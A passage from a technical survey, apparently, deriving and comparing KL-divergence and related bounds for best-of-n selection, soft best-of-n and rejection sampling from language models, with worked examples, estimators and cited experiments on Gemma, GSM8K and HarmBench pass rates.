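The proof starts from a standard exponential random variable E, which has density e⁻ˣ for positive x. An increasing function T turns E into a random score with the same distribution as the score of a base draw: it converts E to its quantile, then looks up the score at that quantile. Because T is increasing, it also turns the largest of n independent exponentials, E⁽ⁿ⁾, into the largest of n scores. (This is Rényi's representation of ordered samples, from 1953.) The same function T acts on both E⁽ⁿ⁾ and E, so the data processing inequality gives

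$$D_{KL}(\text{best score}\,\|\,\text{base score})\;\le\;D_{KL}(E^{(n)}\,\|\,E)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the language model or the scorer. E⁽ⁿ⁾ has density n(1 − e⁻ˣ)ⁿ⁻¹e⁻ˣ, so its density ratio to E is n(1 − e⁻ˣ)ⁿ⁻¹. Substituting u = 1 − e⁻ˣ turns this ratio into n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the integral above gives a divergence of log n − (n−1)/n.

The other step goes from scores back to outputs. If every score belongs to exactly one output, this step leaves the divergence unchanged. Otherwise, Mroueh assumes a "stochastic inverse", a single random rule that maps scores back to outputs and recovers the base distribution from base scores and the best-of-n distribution from winning scores. Such a rule exists when the system breaks ties at random, because an output returned with score s then has the same distribution as a base draw with score s. The data processing inequality then implies that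 this step cannot increase the divergence either.

Mroueh also shows that the formula is an equality when there are infinitely many outputs, each output has a different score, and the cumulative distribution of scores is continuous and strictly increasing. Continuity alone is enough, since the first derivation used nothing else. A language model doesn't meet this condition because it can write only countably many strings, so some scores must have positive probability. For n of 2 or more, the true divergence is therefore strictly below the formula's value. An image generator with continuous outputs and a continuous score could meet the condition.

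### Ties

A system that prefers the shortest of several top-scoring answers has no stochastic inverse of this kind, because the outputs it returns at a given score are shorter than base draws with that score. The bound still holds, and a small device proves it for all cases together. Attach to every draw an independent random number w, uniform between 0 and 1, and let the higher w win whenever scores are equal. Now treat the pair (y, w) as the output. Its position on the line is

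$$u=F^-(y)+w\,\big(F(y)-F^-(y)\big)$$

where F(y) − F⁻(y) is the probability of the whole group of outputs that share y's score. This u is exactly uniform for a base draw, even when the scores take only two values. The first derivation therefore applies to pairs, and their KL divergence is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. Deleting w is the same map on both sides, so the divergence of the outputs alone is no larger.

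A deliberate tie-breaker such as length simply refines the ranking. One ranks by score, then by length, and uses w for whatever ties remain.

With random tie-breaking, selection gives a tied group a total probability of Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, divided among its members in proportion to their base probabilities. Suppose a coding model's programs pass a test suite 20% of the time, and each program scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The best of 10 passes with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.893. Selection therefore makes each passing program 0.893/0.2, or about 4.5, times as likely as before, and each failing program 0.8⁹, or about 0.13, times as likely. The KL divergence is 1.12 nats, compared with 1.403 from the formula.

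### Every rule on independent draws

The formula also covers selection rules that do not rank outputs by a fixed score, as long as n is fixed, the draws are independent and the rule returns one of them. For example, majority voting returns the most common answer among the samples, so whether an answer is chosen depends on the other samples. A judge model that compares candidates in pairs may pick X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. The proof below assumes that the set of possible outputs is finite.

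For any set A of outputs, the counting argument bounds ρ(A) by the probability that at least one draw lands in A. With independent draws this gives

$$\rho(A)\;\le\;1-\big(1-\pi(A)\big)^n$$

Let K be the set of all distributions ρ that satisfy this inequality for every A. Finitely many linear inequalities define K, so it is a convex shape with flat sides and corners. The corners are the *extreme points* of K, the points that are not mixtures of other points in K. We next show that every corner is the distribution best-of-n produces under some ranking of the outputs.

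For each corner, one can choose weights c(y) such that the corner is the only point of K with the highest average weight. List the outputs in order of decreasing weight, y₁ to y_m, write cᵢ for the weight of yᵢ, and let Aᵢ contain the first i of them. Rearranging the sum gives

$$\sum_{y} c(y)\,\rho(y)=c_m+\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}(c_i-c_{i+1})\,\rho(A_i)$$

No bracket is negative, so the average weight is largest when every ρ(Aᵢ) equals its ceiling of 1 − (1−π(Aᵢ))ⁿ. Best-of-n with this list as its ranking returns one of the top i outputs whenever any draw is among them, so it reaches all these ceilings at once and must be the corner.

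Every other point of K is a mixture of corners. A developer can produce any such mixture by choosing a ranking at random and then running best-of-n with it, so K contains exactly the distributions that some rule can reach. KL divergence is convex, which means that a mixture's divergence is at most the weighted average of the divergences of its parts. The largest value over K therefore occurs at a corner, where the formula already applies, and so

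$$D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)\;\le\;\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

for every rule on n independent draws.

In the toy model, K has six corners, one for each ranking of A, B and C. With n = 2, their divergences range from 0.121 to 0.156 nats. The ranking B, A, C has the largest divergence and returns B with probability 0.84, A with 0.15 and C with 0.01. No rule for choosing between two independent draws can move this model's outputs by more than 0.156 nats.

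The bound also holds when there are infinitely many possible outputs. For any division of the outputs into finitely many groups, the inequality for ρ(A) holds for every union of groups, so the bound holds for the KL divergence between the group probabilities. The full KL divergence is the least upper bound of these grouped divergences, so it satisfies the same bound.

A majority vote over 100 independent samples thus has a KL divergence of at most 3.615 nats, and an auditor can use this bound without checking whether the rule amounts to a ranking. The proof uses independence only to cap ρ(A). If the draws depend on one another, that cap can rise to n·π(A), and the proof then guarantees only that the KL divergence is at most log n.

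### Bounds for other divergences

Mroueh uses the same reduction to exponentials to bound several other divergences. Each bound equals the divergence between E⁽ⁿ⁾ and E. The table below lists the bounds and their numerical values for three choices of n. The *chi-squared divergence* is the average of (r − 1)² over base outputs, where r is the density ratio. The *Hellinger distance*, as defined here, is the average of (1 − √r)² over base outputs and is at most 2.

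| Divergence | Bound | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, selected to base | log n − (n−1)/n | 0.193 | 1.403 | 3.615 |
| KL, base to selected | n − 1 − log n | 0.307 | 6.697 | 94.39 |
| Rényi, order α | log(n^α / (α(n−1)+1)) / (α−1) | 0.288 (α = 2) | 1.661 (α = 2) | 3.917 (α = 2) |
| Chi-squared | (n−1)² / (2n−1) | 0.333 | 4.263 | 49.25 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.250 | 0.697 | 0.945 |
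| Hellinger | 2(√n − 1)² / (n+1) | 0.114 | 0.850 | 1.604 |

The chi-squared entry is easy to check by hand. The density ratio averages 1 over the base distribution, so the average of (r − 1)² equals the average of r² minus 1. With r = n·uⁿ⁻¹,

$$\int_0^1 n^2u^{2n-2}\,du-1=\frac{n^2}{2n-1}-1=\frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}$$

For n = 2 the bound is 1/3. The toy model's density ratios of 0.3, 1.2 and 1.9 give 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.252, which is below it.

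The total variation entry is the most that best-of-n can add to the probability of any category of output. Best-of-n raises the probability of outputs whose density ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹ is above 1, which are those with u above n^(−1/(n−1)). For n = 10, this threshold is 0.774. A base draw lies above it with probability 0.226, and the best of ten draws does with probability 0.923. The difference is 0.697, so no category can gain more than 0.697 in probability.

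All these bounds hold for every rule that selects from n independent draws, not only best-of-n. The KL divergence in both directions and the chi-squared, total variation and Hellinger measures are all convex in ρ, so each also reaches its maximum at a corner of K. For Rényi divergence, the same argument applies to the sum inside the logarithm.

The Rényi row connects the formula with the counting bound. At n = 100 the Rényi bound is 3.615 nats in the limit of order 1, 3.917 at order 2 and 4.350 at order 10, and it approaches log 100, or 4.605, as the order grows. Drawing the samples independently does not lower the general bound on max-divergence, because a very rare output with the top score still has a density ratio close to n.

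## When the best-of-n formula is exact and when it is loose

The formula log n − (n−1)/n gives the exact KL divergence when scores are continuous. The true divergence is lower when individual outputs have noticeable probability, when outputs tie, or when the score leaves part of the choice to chance. The gap can range from far below a thousandth of a nat to several nats, depending mostly on how likely the winning outputs already were under the base distribution.

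### The coin example

For the two-output model from the previous section, where 0 and 1 are equally likely and the score prefers 1, Beirami and colleagues give the exact divergence:

$$D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=\log 2-h(2^{-n}),\qquad h(x)=-x\log x-(1-x)\log(1-x)$$

The term h(2⁻ⁿ) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the divergence rises towards log 2 and stops there.

| n | True KL (nats) | Formula (nats) | Gap |
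|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.193 | 0.062 |
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.636 | 0.177 |
| 10 | 0.685 | 1.403 | 0.717 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 3.615 | 2.922 |
| 1000 | 0.693 | 5.909 | 5.216 |

Selecting from ten draws raises the probability of output 1 from a half to nearly one, and more draws can barely raise it further. The formula's value keeps growing because it assumes that every extra draw might turn up something better.

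### What the gap consists of

In the line picture from the previous section, the formula is the divergence of the rightmost of n random points, while the output records only which segment the point fell in. By the chain rule, the difference is

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}-D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y\rho(y)\,D(y)$$

where D(y) is the KL divergence between the winning point's position inside y's segment and a uniformly random position there. Winning points crowd towards the right end of a segment, so D(y) is positive for n of 2 or more. In a very short segment there is little room for crowding, and D(y) is close to zero.

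Beirami and colleagues use this sum to prove that the gap is at most

$$2n(n-1)\,e^{-H_2},\qquad H_2=-\log\sum_y\pi(y)^2$$

H₂ is the *Rényi entropy of order 2*, a measure of how widely the base distribution spreads over its outputs. For L equally likely outputs, it is log L. The quantity e^(−H₂) is the probability that two independent draws are identical. A batch of n draws contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the bound is four times the expected number of identical pairs in the batch. The formula is almost exact when a batch almost never contains identical outputs. If no output has probability above δ, the bound is at most 2n(n−1)δ.

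This is more cautious than it needs to be, and a short calculation improves it. D(y) is at most the log of the largest density ratio within the segment, which is nF(y)ⁿ⁻¹π(y)/ρ(y). Since log x is at most x − 1, and ρ(y) is at least nF⁻(y)ⁿ⁻¹π(y),

$$\rho(y)\,D(y)\;\le\;n\,\pi(y)\left[F(y)^{n-1}-F^-(y)^{n-1}\right]$$

The bracket is the probability that best-of-(n−1) returns y, so summing over outputs bounds the gap by n times the average base probability of a best-of-(n−1) winner. If no output has base probability above δ, the gap is at most nδ.

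For long texts this is negligible. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has probability 4 × 10⁻²⁰. If no answer to the prompt is much more likely than that and the scores do not tie, the formula is exact for any practical n.

In the other direction, let ε be the base probability of the highest-scoring output. Best-of-n favours higher-scoring outputs more strongly, so the top output has the largest density ratio, and that ratio cannot exceed 1/ε. The KL divergence is therefore at most log(1/ε), and the gap is at least

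$$\log(n\varepsilon)-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Beirami and colleagues prove a slightly sharper bound by keeping only the top output's term in the sum above. It also grows like log(nε), and it is positive for every n of 2 or more. For the coin at n = 10, the true gap is 0.717 nats; the simple version gives 0.709 and theirs gives 0.716.

### The rule of thumb

The formula's accuracy depends on nε, the expected number of times the winning output appears in a batch of n samples. The formula is accurate when nε is well below 1, but it overestimates by about log(nε) − 1 when nε is well above 1. A model with 100 equally likely outputs, all with different scores, is an easy test case because ε is 0.01 whichever output wins.

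| n | nε | True KL (nats) | Formula (nats) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.402 | 1.403 | 0.0004 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.574 | 3.615 | 0.041 |
| 300 | 3 | 4.400 | 4.707 | 0.307 |
| 1000 | 10 | 4.605 | 5.909 | 1.304 |

The true divergence cannot exceed log 100, or 4.605 nats, but the formula passes that value at n of about 270. The formula's error grows gradually, and at nε = 1 it is only about 1% too high. Beirami and colleagues plotted the same comparison for uniform distributions over 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 outputs, and the true curve levelled off once n roughly equalled the number of outputs.

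The table also shows that the entropy bound can be weak. At n = 10 it allows a gap of 1.8 nats, more than the formula's whole value, while the nδ bound allows a gap of 0.1 nats.

A very likely output makes the formula loose only if best-of-n tends to select it. Suppose a model gives the same word-for-word refusal half the time and spreads the other half of its probability over a huge number of answers. If the scorer ranks the refusal last, the refusal adds 0.0014 nats to the gap at n = 10, although two draws match at least a quarter of the time and the entropy bound is at least 45 nats. If the scorer ranks the refusal first, the gap is at least 0.716 nats, as with the coin.

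The output that best-of-n usually returns can also change as n grows. In one example from Beirami and colleagues, the best of five outputs has probability 10⁻⁴ and the other four share the rest equally. With 100 draws, the system nearly always returns the second-best output, and the divergence is 1.41 nats, while the formula gives 3.62. At around 10,000 draws, the system usually returns the best output, and the divergence is 5.67 nats. With more draws, the divergence approaches log 10⁴, or 9.21 nats. A developer who saw the divergence flatten at n = 100 might wrongly conclude that further draws would change nothing.

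### Ties

With random tie-breaking, all outputs that share a score behave like one output with their combined probability, so ε can be large for long texts even though each text is extremely rare. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) notes in an appendix that ties limit how far best-of-n can move a model's outputs. If a judge model scores answers from 1 to 10 and gives 30% of them a 10, the KL divergence cannot exceed log(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats, however many draws the system makes. The formula passes that value at n = 8. Pass/fail scores are the extreme case, which the next section covers.

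This cap disappears if the system breaks ties by length, because ε is then the probability of the shortest top-scoring answers.

### Scores that leave the choice to chance

Suppose a scorer gives each draw a random number that doesn't depend on its text. Each of the n draws is equally likely to have the highest number, so the returned text has exactly the base distribution, and its KL divergence is 0 for every n. At n = 1000 the formula gives 5.9 nats, which is how far the distribution of the winning score has moved from that of a single draw's score.

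Real scorers are usually somewhere between the two extremes. A judge model that samples its verdicts may give the same answer a 7 one time and an 8 the next. If a scorer works properly on a random half of requests and returns random numbers on the rest, the selected text follows an equal mixture of the best-of-n distribution and π. KL divergence is convex, so the mixture's divergence is at most half the formula's value. An auditor can claim this reduction only with evidence of how noisy the scorer is, because the noise cannot be inferred from the procedure's structure alone.

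### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) chooses among the n samples at random, using the weights exp(sᵢ/β) described earlier. A very low temperature β gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very high one gives a uniform choice, which leaves the base distribution unchanged. As n grows at a fixed temperature, the distribution of the returned text approaches a *tilted distribution*, with probabilities proportional to π(y)·exp(s(y)/β). No other distribution with the same KL divergence from the base has a higher average score.

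The KL bounds in that paper measure the remaining distance between the tilted target and soft best-of-n. They do not measure the distance from the base. For scores between 0 and 1, the divergence from the target to soft best-of-n is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)$$

With 100 draws, this bound is 0.014 nats at β = 0.5 and 0.37 nats at β = 0.2, but at β = 0.1 it is 55 nats, which is too large to be useful. The paper also proves that the 1/n rate cannot be improved in general.

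*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) bounds the distance from soft best-of-n to the base model. For scores between 0 and 1, the bound is the log of n/(1 + (n−1)e^(−1/β)). The counting argument showed that the density ratio is at most this same fraction, so the bound also applies to the max-divergence. The bound falls as the temperature β rises. The values below are for n = 100.

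| Temperature β | Bound (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.983 |
| 0.5 | 1.938 |
| 0.2 | 4.094 |
| 0.1 | 4.601 |

Aminian and colleagues acknowledge that their bound tends to log n at low temperatures, which is looser than the best-of-n formula, and they leave a tighter bound to future work. The best-of-n formula already provides one, because it covers every rule that returns one of n independent draws, as explained in the previous section. One can therefore quote the smaller of the two bounds. At n = 100, the formula gives 3.615 nats, which is the smaller bound when β is below about 0.25.

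A higher temperature is useful because scorers make mistakes. Aminian and colleagues sampled answers from Olmo-2 1B, a small model, using prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, and had a separate judge model rate how harmless the selected answers were. With a weak scorer, ordinary best-of-n did worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the damage.

Their bound uses only the range of the scores, so it doesn't account for the effect of atoms. For the coin with scores 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, the tilted target returns 1 with probability 0.881, and its divergence from the base is 0.328 nats. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* proves that soft best-of-n is never farther from the base than its target is. Its divergence is therefore at most 0.328 nats for any n, while the range bound is 1.938 nats at n = 100.

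For a language model the target's divergence is usually unknown, but the selection weights provide another ceiling. If candidate i has probability λᵢ of being the one returned, compute

$$\hat D=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log(n\lambda_i)$$

for each batch. This is 0 when all candidates have equal weight and log n when one candidate has all of it. For example, weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.446 nats. The average of D̂ over batches is an upper bound on the KL divergence, by the data processing inequality. D̂ is the divergence between picking a position in the batch by weight and picking one uniformly. Reading off the text at the chosen position is the same map in both cases, and a uniform pick returns a text with the base distribution.

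*Universal Bounds* shows that the average of D̂ exceeds the target's divergence by less than log 2 for any scores, and a numerical search in the paper suggests the true maximum excess is nearer 0.15 nats. The paper also tests the bound on a model with eight possible outputs, where everything can be computed exactly. When the high scores were moved from the most likely outputs to the rarest, with the range of scores fixed, the true divergence changed a great deal and the average of D̂ followed it closely, while the range bound stayed the same. At very low temperatures, one candidate has nearly all the weight and D̂ approaches log n, so the best-of-n formula is again the better choice.

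### Estimating the divergence from the returned outputs

For ordinary best-of-n, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the base probability ε of the output the system returned. Write q = (1−ε)ⁿ for the probability that n draws all miss an output of probability ε. The estimator is then

$$d_n(\varepsilon)=(1-q)\,\log\frac{1-q}{\varepsilon}\;+\;q\left[\log\frac{nq}{1-\varepsilon}-\frac{n-1}{n}\right]$$

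The first term is the exact contribution of a top-scoring output with probability ε, and the second treats everything below it as continuous. If ε is the probability of the top output, d_n(ε) is a proven upper bound on the KL divergence. But a developer who sees only the winner of each batch can't be sure that any winner is the model's top-scoring output. The estimator therefore uses each winner's probability as ε and averages over many batches.

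The developer gets ε by adding up the log probabilities of the tokens in the returned text. The method therefore can't be used on the systems described in the first section that hide these log probabilities or can't compute them.

The estimator always lies between 0 and the value of the best-of-n formula, so at n = 100 its standard deviation is at most 1.81 nats. Averaging over 400 winners reduces the standard error to at most 0.09 nats. Beirami and colleagues warn that the variance can be high when only some batches contain a rare top output.

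They conjecture that the estimator's average is never below the true divergence. They give no proof, but tens of thousands of randomly generated test cases agreed with it. No later paper seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture. It does, however, follow from the expression for the gap given earlier. The estimator subtracts from the formula the amount

$$\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\,D_{top}(\varepsilon)$$

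where D_top(ε) is the value D(y) would have for a segment of length ε at the very top of the line. The returned output's own segment has the same length, but it ends at F(y), which may be lower.

To compare the two, we rescale each segment to run from t = 0 to t = 1. The winning point then has a density proportional to (1 + κt)ⁿ⁻¹, where κ is the segment's length divided by its starting point. A segment lower on the line has a larger κ. The divergence from uniform rises with κ, because its derivative is the covariance of the log density and the log density's derivative with respect to κ, both of which increase with t. So D(y) is at least D_top(π(y)). The factor in front of D_top is at most 1, so the estimator subtracts, on average, no more than the true gap, and its mean is an upper bound on the KL divergence.

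This proof assumes that no two texts have the same score. The result still holds when ties are broken at random, because one text is less probable than its whole tied group, and a smaller ε makes the estimate larger. But the estimate can then be much too high.

### The experiments with Gemma

Beirami and colleagues tried the estimator on Gemma 2 9B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, at temperature 1. They chose four prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset. The model had to turn "It is going to rain tomorrow" into a yes/no question, name the capital of France, explain what a computer motherboard does, and give three tips for staying healthy. They scored the answers in two ways, by log probability under the model itself and by shortness.

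For two of the four prompts, including the one about France, the formula was already loose at around n = 20. The model has only a few likely ways to name the capital. When answers are scored by log probability, the top-ranked answer is the model's most likely one, so ε is as large as it can be. If that answer had probability 0.5, a batch of 20 would contain ten copies of it on average, and the divergence could not exceed 0.693 nats, while the formula gives 2.046. On these prompts the estimator stayed close to the proven upper bound, which is d_n evaluated at the top output's probability. Trends were similar when answers were scored by shortness.

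A second set of prompts consisted of requests for German and French translations of the sentence "I want to buy bread", which has few natural translations, and of the paper's own abstract, which has a great many.

These experiments illustrate the mechanism but do not measure how often it matters. Beirami and colleagues describe the Alpaca prompts as "cherry picked", and neither score resembles a trained reward model. The comparison curve is also less certain when the score is shortness. They used 100 samples to bound the probability of the top-scoring output. This is safe for log probability, because the true top output can only be likelier than the best one sampled. For shortness, an output outside the sample may be shorter and much rarer, in which case the curve is not a valid upper bound.

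### Evaluating best-of-n without output probabilities

A developer who can sample from a model but cannot see its probabilities can still estimate density ratios from ranks. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, write the density ratio of an output, when scores are unique, as

$$\frac{\rho(y)}{\pi(y)}=\sum_{\ell=0}^{n-1}F(y)^{\,n-1-\ell}\,F^-(y)^{\,\ell}$$

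This is the exact best-of-n probability divided by π(y), simplified so that π(y) no longer appears. Fresh draws are enough to estimate F and F⁻, as explained in the first section.

Schweisthal and colleagues use these ratios to estimate the average true reward of best-of-n from logged data, where only one answer per prompt has a known reward. They estimate the winners' reward with a prediction model, then correct its errors using the logged rewards, weighted by density ratio. One pool of m extra draws per prompt is enough for every n up to m + 1. They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three generating models and two scorers. With one scorer, the selected answers' scores kept rising with n, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. At n = 256, using the weighted rewards without the prediction model made the confidence intervals 1.7 to 5.5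 times as wide.

The weighting is noisy at large n because few logged answers resemble winners. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* measures this with the relative effective sample size, 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. For continuous scores and n = 256 this is about 0.008, so 1,000 logged answers are about as informative as 8 real winners. The noise is lower when a single text has substantial probability (an atom). If half the model's draws on a prompt are the top-ranked text, no density ratio exceeds 2, and the relative effective sample size is at least 0.5.

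The same ranks could provide an estimate of the KL divergence, but it would be biased low, because an estimated ratio that is right on average has a log that is too low on average. *Universal Bounds* uses this bias to get a lower bound for soft best-of-n. For each returned text, it draws fresh sets of n − 1 competitors, averages the text's chance of selection against them and multiplies by n to estimate the ratio. The mean log of this estimate is never above the true divergence and approaches it as the number of competitor sets grows. Together with the average of D̂, this bounds the divergence of soft best-of-n from both sides using only scores. For ordinary best-of-n the lower bound can be useless, because a text that loses to every set of competitors has an estimated ratio of zero, whose log is minus infinity.

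## Rejection sampling and the cost log(1/p)

A coding tool with a test suite can keep drawing programs until one passes, then return that program. This is rejection sampling on an event, the set of acceptable outputs, and the pass rate p is the probability of that set under the base model. Beirami and colleagues call the method "rewind-and-repeat" when the event is a score above some threshold. The KL divergence of the resulting output distribution from the base model is exactly log(1/p), whereas best-of-n has only an upper bound. But p depends on the model and the prompt, so p can't be determined from the procedure alone.

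### Why the cost is exact

Let y be an acceptable output. The procedure returns y on trial k if the first k − 1 draws fail and draw k is y. Summing over k gives

$$\rho(y)=\sum_{k\ge1}(1-p)^{k-1}\,\pi(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{p}$$

Every acceptable output becomes 1/p times as likely, and every other output gets probability zero. The log density ratio is therefore log(1/p) for everything the procedure can return, and so are the KL divergence and the max-divergence. The Rényi divergence of order α comes to the same number:

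$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_{y\ \text{accepted}}\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{p}\right)^{\alpha}\pi(y)^{1-\alpha}=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\left(p^{-\alpha}\cdot p\right)=\log\frac1p$$

If 20% of a model's programs pass, rejection sampling makes each passing program five times as likely, and the Rényi divergence from the model's original distribution is log 5 ≈ 1.609 nats at every order. Atoms and ties don't change this. According to *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010), the divergence is the same at every order only if the density ratio is constant over the selected outputs. Any other kind of selection has a KL divergence strictly below its max-divergence.

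No procedure that returns only acceptable outputs can cost less. Suppose another such procedure has output distribution σ. Its density ratio σ(y)/π(y) is σ(y)/ρ(y) times 1/p, and averaging the logs gives

$$D_{KL}(\sigma\,\|\,\pi)=D_{KL}(\sigma\,\|\,\rho)+\log\frac1p$$

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when σ = ρ. Of all the distributions that always meet the condition, ρ therefore changes the model the least, which is why Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) take it as their ideal in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*.

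Kim and colleagues tested conditions that the base model seldom meets. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, writes a 30-token text containing "amazing" with probability about 0.0023, so log(1/p) is 6.07 nats and rejection sampling takes 435 draws on average. They trained a second model to imitate the accepted texts and ran rejection sampling on that model, which raised the pass rate to 0.416. In another experiment, a version of GPT-2 had to give a happy ending to a story with a gloomy opening, and the same method raised the pass rate from 0.005 to 0.306.

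The identity above explains why this works, with the trained model in place of π and the ideal distribution in place of σ. The divergence from the ideal to the trained model equals the log of the mean number of draws plus the remaining error in the returned texts. Training that reduces this sum lowers the upper bound on both terms. Prompting the model to use the word also raised the pass rate, but the accepted texts were less varied, and the word tended to come near the start.

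With a pass rate of 0.416, the returned texts are only 0.88 nats from the *trained* model, but they are still at least 6.07 nats from Gemma-2B because every one contains "amazing". If a developer tunes a model to pass its filter more often, the new pass rate doesn't show that the outputs have stayed close to the original model.

### Filters with a random verdict

Some filters accept an output y only with some probability a(y). The density ratio is then a(y)/p, where p is the average acceptance probability over base draws, and

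$$D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=\log\frac1p+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}\big[\log a(y)\big]$$

The second term is never positive, so log(1/p) remains an upper bound on the KL divergence, and on the max-divergence too.

Such filters can sample exactly from the tilted distribution of the previous section, here with β = 1. The sampler accepts a draw with probability exp(s(y) − B), where B is at least as large as every score. For the fair coin, let the scores of outputs 0 and 1 be 0 and 2. With B = 2, the sampler always accepts a 1 and accepts a 0 with probability 0.135. The pass rate is 0.568, so the bound is 0.566 nats, while the true divergence is 0.328 nats. If the developer sets B = 3 to be safe, the pass rate falls to 0.209 and the bound rises to 1.566 nats, although the distribution of returned outputs is unchanged.

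A loose B also wastes draws. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this sampler at every denoising step of a diffusion model. If scores range from −B to B, the mean number of draws per step can reach e^(2B). The paper's method learns a lower ceiling for each step and accepts a small error when a score exceeds it. On a two-dimensional test problem, this method used 12.5 times fewer queries to the model than plain rejection sampling and gave similar results.

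*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a fallible verifier by its probabilities of accepting a correct candidate and a wrong one. Say these are 0.9 and 0.05, and the model is right 10% of the time. The pass rate is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135, and only two thirds of the accepted answers are correct. If the verifier always gives the same text the same verdict, the KL divergence is exactly log(1/0.135), or 2.00 nats. If it errs at random on each call, regardless of the text, the divergence is 0.93 nats. Real verifiers probably fall in between because, as the paper notes, repeated calls on one candidate are not independent. In all these cases, the p in log(1/p) is the filter's acceptance rate, not the model's accuracy.

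### Estimating the cost from the number of trials

A developer who doesn't know p does see M, the number of trials until acceptance. Beirami and colleagues propose the harmonic number

$$H_{M-1}=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{M-1}$$

as an estimate of the KL divergence, with H₀ = 0. A run that succeeds on the tenth trial gives H₉, or 2.83 nats.

They prove that the mean of this estimate is exactly log(1/p). A short way to see it is to ask how often each fraction 1/i is part of the sum. It is there whenever M is greater than i, which means that the first i draws all failed, and this has probability (1−p)ⁱ. Hence

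$$\mathbb{E}[H_{M-1}]=\sum_{i\ge1}\frac{(1-p)^i}{i}=-\log\big(1-(1-p)\big)=\log\frac1p$$

where the middle step is the power series of the logarithm.

The more obvious estimate, log M, is too low on average, by about 0.58 nats when p is small, because the logarithm is concave. Counting the passes in a fixed number of draws, N, doesn't work either, because all the draws may fail, which makes the estimate infinite. van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, explain that no correction can remove the bias entirely, because the average of any estimate based on N draws is a polynomial in p and log(1/p) is not. They use the harmonic estimator to fit models of human behaviour, where a "pass" is a simulated response that matches what a participant did, and they trace it to a 1959 paper by de Groot.

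A single run is very noisy. Van Opheusden and colleagues give the variance as

$$\sum_{k\ge1}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k^2}<\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The estimate of log(1/p) from a single run has a standard deviation that is always below 1.28 nats. For p = 0.1, the standard deviation is 1.14 nats around a mean of 2.30, and one run in ten succeeds on the first draw and gives an estimate of zero. If the first acceptance comes on draw M = 10, a 90% confidence interval for log(1/p) goes from about 1.3 to 5.3 nats.

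One can average repeated runs on the same prompt, but *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (Mendo, 2024) gives a more efficient method. If sampling continues until r outputs have passed, and N is the total number of draws, then H_{N−1} − H_{r−1} also has mean log(1/p), and its variance is below 1/(r−1). A standard error of 0.1 nats needs at most 101 passes, whereas averaging separate runs can take 165. If the 101st pass comes on draw 1,000, the estimate is 2.30 nats. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, though, 101 passes take about 101,000 draws.

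### Averages that hide rare passes

A service that handles many prompts can estimate its average KL divergence from just one run per prompt. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the estimated average over those prompts is at most 0.041 nats. The average can be small even if the divergence on some prompts is very large.

A low average KL divergence can hide large shifts on a few prompts. Suppose the pass rate is 0.5 on 99% of prompts and one in a million on the rest. The average divergence is 0.82 nats, but on one prompt in a hundred it is 13.8 nats, and selection makes each accepted output a million times as likely. Pooling the draws obscures these shifts even more, because the average pass rate is 0.495 and log(1/0.495) is only 0.70 nats.

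Real pass rates can be spread this widely. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) looked at the single-attempt success rates of the Pythia family of language models on 128 mathematics problems, and of frontier systems on 159 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. In both cases the number of prompts with very low success rates fell off slowly, roughly as a power law. One model, Llama 3 8B Instruction Tuned, had no such tail.

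As an example of such a tail, suppose the pass rate p has density 0.3·p^(−0.7) between 0 and 1, where the exponent is illustrative, not fitted. The average pass rate is 23%, and log(1/0.23) is about 1.47 nats, but the average of log(1/p) over prompts is 3.33 nats. About 1.6% of prompts have a pass rate below one in a million. After 10,000 draws, 5.7% of requests still have no accepted output, and the mean number of draws over all prompts is infinite. An operator who abandons the slow requests and omits them from the average excludes those with the highest log(1/p). A guarantee about rare harms should use the lowest pass rate on any prompt.

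### A cap on the number of trials

In practice a system stops after some number n of trials. Suppose it then returns one of the failed outputs. This is equivalent to best-of-n with a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, provided that best-of-n breaks ties at random. In both procedures a passing output comes back whenever at least one of n draws passes, which has probability

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

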